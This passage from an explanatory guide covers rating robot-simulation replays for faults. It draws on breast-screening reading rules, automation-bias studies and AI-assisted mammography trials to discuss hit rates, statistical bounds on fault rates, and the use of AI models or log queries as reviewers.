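Counting every report makes sense if a miss would do serious harm and checking a report takes little time. Requiring both raters to agree saves engineers' time but misses most of the faults. Adding a third rater misses fewer faults and takes less of the engineers' time than relying on one rater, but she would have to watch about 186 disputed episodes.

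Breast screening programmes have different rules for deciding which women need more tests. In the Dutch programme, one radiologist's suspicion was enough. British screening uses a third reader to settle disagreements, while German radiologists discuss suspicious cases at a conference, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. An abstract in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024) reports that radiologists at one unit in Northern Ireland discussed 815 disputed cases over two years and sent 312 of the women for further tests, which found 40 cancers.

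Cases that a meeting dismisses deserve some suspicion. Two earlier studies found that women were more likely to develop cancer before the next screening if a consensus meeting had dismissed their mammograms than if both readers had cleared them.

Reviewers can often settle a dispute better by rerunning the episode than by voting. If raters disagree about whether one robot blocked another, an engineer can move the first robot aside and rerun the episode to see whether its teammate gets through sooner. If there are too many disputes to rerun them all, she can rerun a random sample of the ones the raters dismissed. Several real faults in that sample would show that the raters are dismissing reports too readily.

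### Reporting the results

A report should give the hit rate and the false alarm rate with the counts behind them, such as "18 of 30 seeded blockages" and "10 of 100 sound episodes". The share of correct verdicts is not an adequate substitute, because someone who approved all 1,000 episodes above without watching them would be right 98 per cent of the time.

The share of episodes that raters report is also a poor estimate of the fault rate. In the example it is 11 per cent, more than five times the true rate. If the hit rate and false alarm rate are known, a correction is possible:

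fault rate = (share reported − false alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, the calculation gives (0.11 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 2 per cent, which is the correct fault rate. But a small error in the false alarm rate would change the estimate substantially. With the same reports, the estimate would be 3.9 per cent if the false alarm rate were 9 per cent, and zero if it were 11 per cent. When faults are this rare, it is safer to check each report individually.

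Suppose instead that raters watch 300 randomly chosen episodes and find no fault that checking confirms. If they never miss a fault and the true fault rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, which is therefore the 95 per cent upper bound on the fault rate. Dividing 3 by the number of episodes gives a quick approximation of this bound.

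Raters who miss faults provide weaker evidence. With a hit rate h, the chance that an episode contains a fault and the raters find it is p × h, so the bound becomes:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (number of episodes × h)

For a single reviewer with a hit rate of 23.3 per cent, the bound is 3 ÷ (300 × 0.233), or about 4.3 per cent. The table also gives the bound for the two groups of five from the earlier example.

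| Reviewers | Hit rate | Upper bound after 300 clean episodes | Clean episodes needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 1.0% | 300 |
| Five, independent misses | 73% | 1.4% | About 410 |
| Five, half of the faults hidden | 48% | 2.1% | About 630 |
| One | 23.3% | 4.3% | About 1,290 |

These bounds are calculated as if the hit rate were known exactly. If raters found 7 of 30 seeded faults, their true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 41 per cent. At 12 per cent, the bound after 300 clean episodes would be over 8 per cent. If real faults are harder to find than seeded ones, the bound would be higher still.

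### Giving raters advice from a program

A program can save raters time by choosing which episodes need more attention. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a trial in which Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The program also marked suspicious areas.

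Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared in the group screened with AI and 1.76 in the group screened without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial showed only that the rate with AI was no more than 20 per cent higher. AI also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*).

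A replay team could copy this arrangement by having a program read the logs and send the most suspicious episodes to two raters. Developers of mammography software have many confirmed cancers to learn from, but a new team of agents has no such record. Sorting the episodes may also change how raters judge them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously shift their threshold when a list contains more cancers than usual. Seeding faults in both queues would show whether raters have become careless with the episodes the program marks as safe.

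Wrong advice can make people's judgments much less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which would have encouraged trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists who knew a program was wrong so often might have relied on it less.

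Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience and tracked their eye movements. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers typically caught 71 per cent of a group of cancers on their own. Six weeks later, using a commercial AI tool that had missed all of those cancers, they caught 39 per cent. Their eyes stopped slightly less often and for slightly less time with the tool, but these changes seem too small to explain the drop.

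With the tool, the readers also correctly cleared 39 per cent of the healthy mammograms it had wrongly marked, compared with 21 per cent without it. They may therefore have been more reluctant to report anything in the second round, as well as misled by the absence of marks from the tool.

Experience sometimes protects readers from an AI's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 brain scans unremarkable when reading alone, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked something. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable in both cases. Readers can inspect and reject a false mark like these, but they have no mark to inspect when a program misses a fault.

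Raters should record a verdict before they see the program's advice. The organisers can then count how often raters withdraw a correct report because the program found nothing. Greater agreement between raters doesn't prove greater accuracy. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, AI advice improved readers' accuracy and raised agreement between them from 26 to 72 per cent, but readers followed the AI 70 per cent of the time when it missed an abnormality.

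### Using AI models as viewers

AI models can watch far more episodes than people can, and the best ones now answer most simple questions about pictures correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related questions.

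Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. The questions came from a process that selected for model failures, so error rates on ordinary pictures may be lower. But these were single questions, and following six robots through an episode gives a model many more chances to make a mistake.

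Gameplay video is closer to a replay. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (2026) found in April that models struggled to identify glitches and when they occurred. Models can also mistake unusual but valid play for a glitch. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a test on 41 hours of gameplay in which only half of one model's reports were correct. Newer models would probably do better.

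Several models can't replace several independent reviewers, because the models can share the same weaknesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined visual tasks that at least five models had failed, and typically 80 per cent of the failures on a task had the same cause. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models tested before the latest update failed the same 16 per cent of questions in every run, and tracking was among the remaining weaknesses.

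A model can still be a useful extra reader alongside people if someone checks its reports. It should take the same test as the human raters, with seeded faults and sound episodes, and take it several times, since one good run may not be repeated. If the simulator's log is available, the model should get positions and events as text, because it handles text better than pictures. It should also be a different model from the one that controls the agents, since models may prefer their own output.

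### When to measure or intervene

Some parts of a question don't need a viewer. If the log records where each robot was, a program can find every time a robot occupied a doorway for more than ten seconds while a loaded teammate stood outside. It can do this as reliably for 1,290 episodes as for one. Raters can then review the cases it finds, along with a random sample of the others in case the definition was too narrow.

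Measurement should also replace human rating when raters still miss seeded faults that an informed viewer can see, even after training and with a better view. Raising the hit rate from 23.3 to 46.6 per cent halves the number of clean episodes needed, and even a simple program may achieve a still higher hit rate for an event as well defined as a blocked doorway.

Answering a question about causes requires an intervention. If raters suspect that a robot waits at the door because it expects its partner to bring a box, an engineer can rerun the episode with the partner sent elsewhere or replaced by a different one. She should also rerun the unaltered episode for comparison.

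When nobody knows what might be wrong, it makes sense to watch first and intervene later. A rater might notice that two robots always hesitate at the same door. The log can show how often this happens, and a rerun with one robot removed can show whether they are reacting to each other or to the door.
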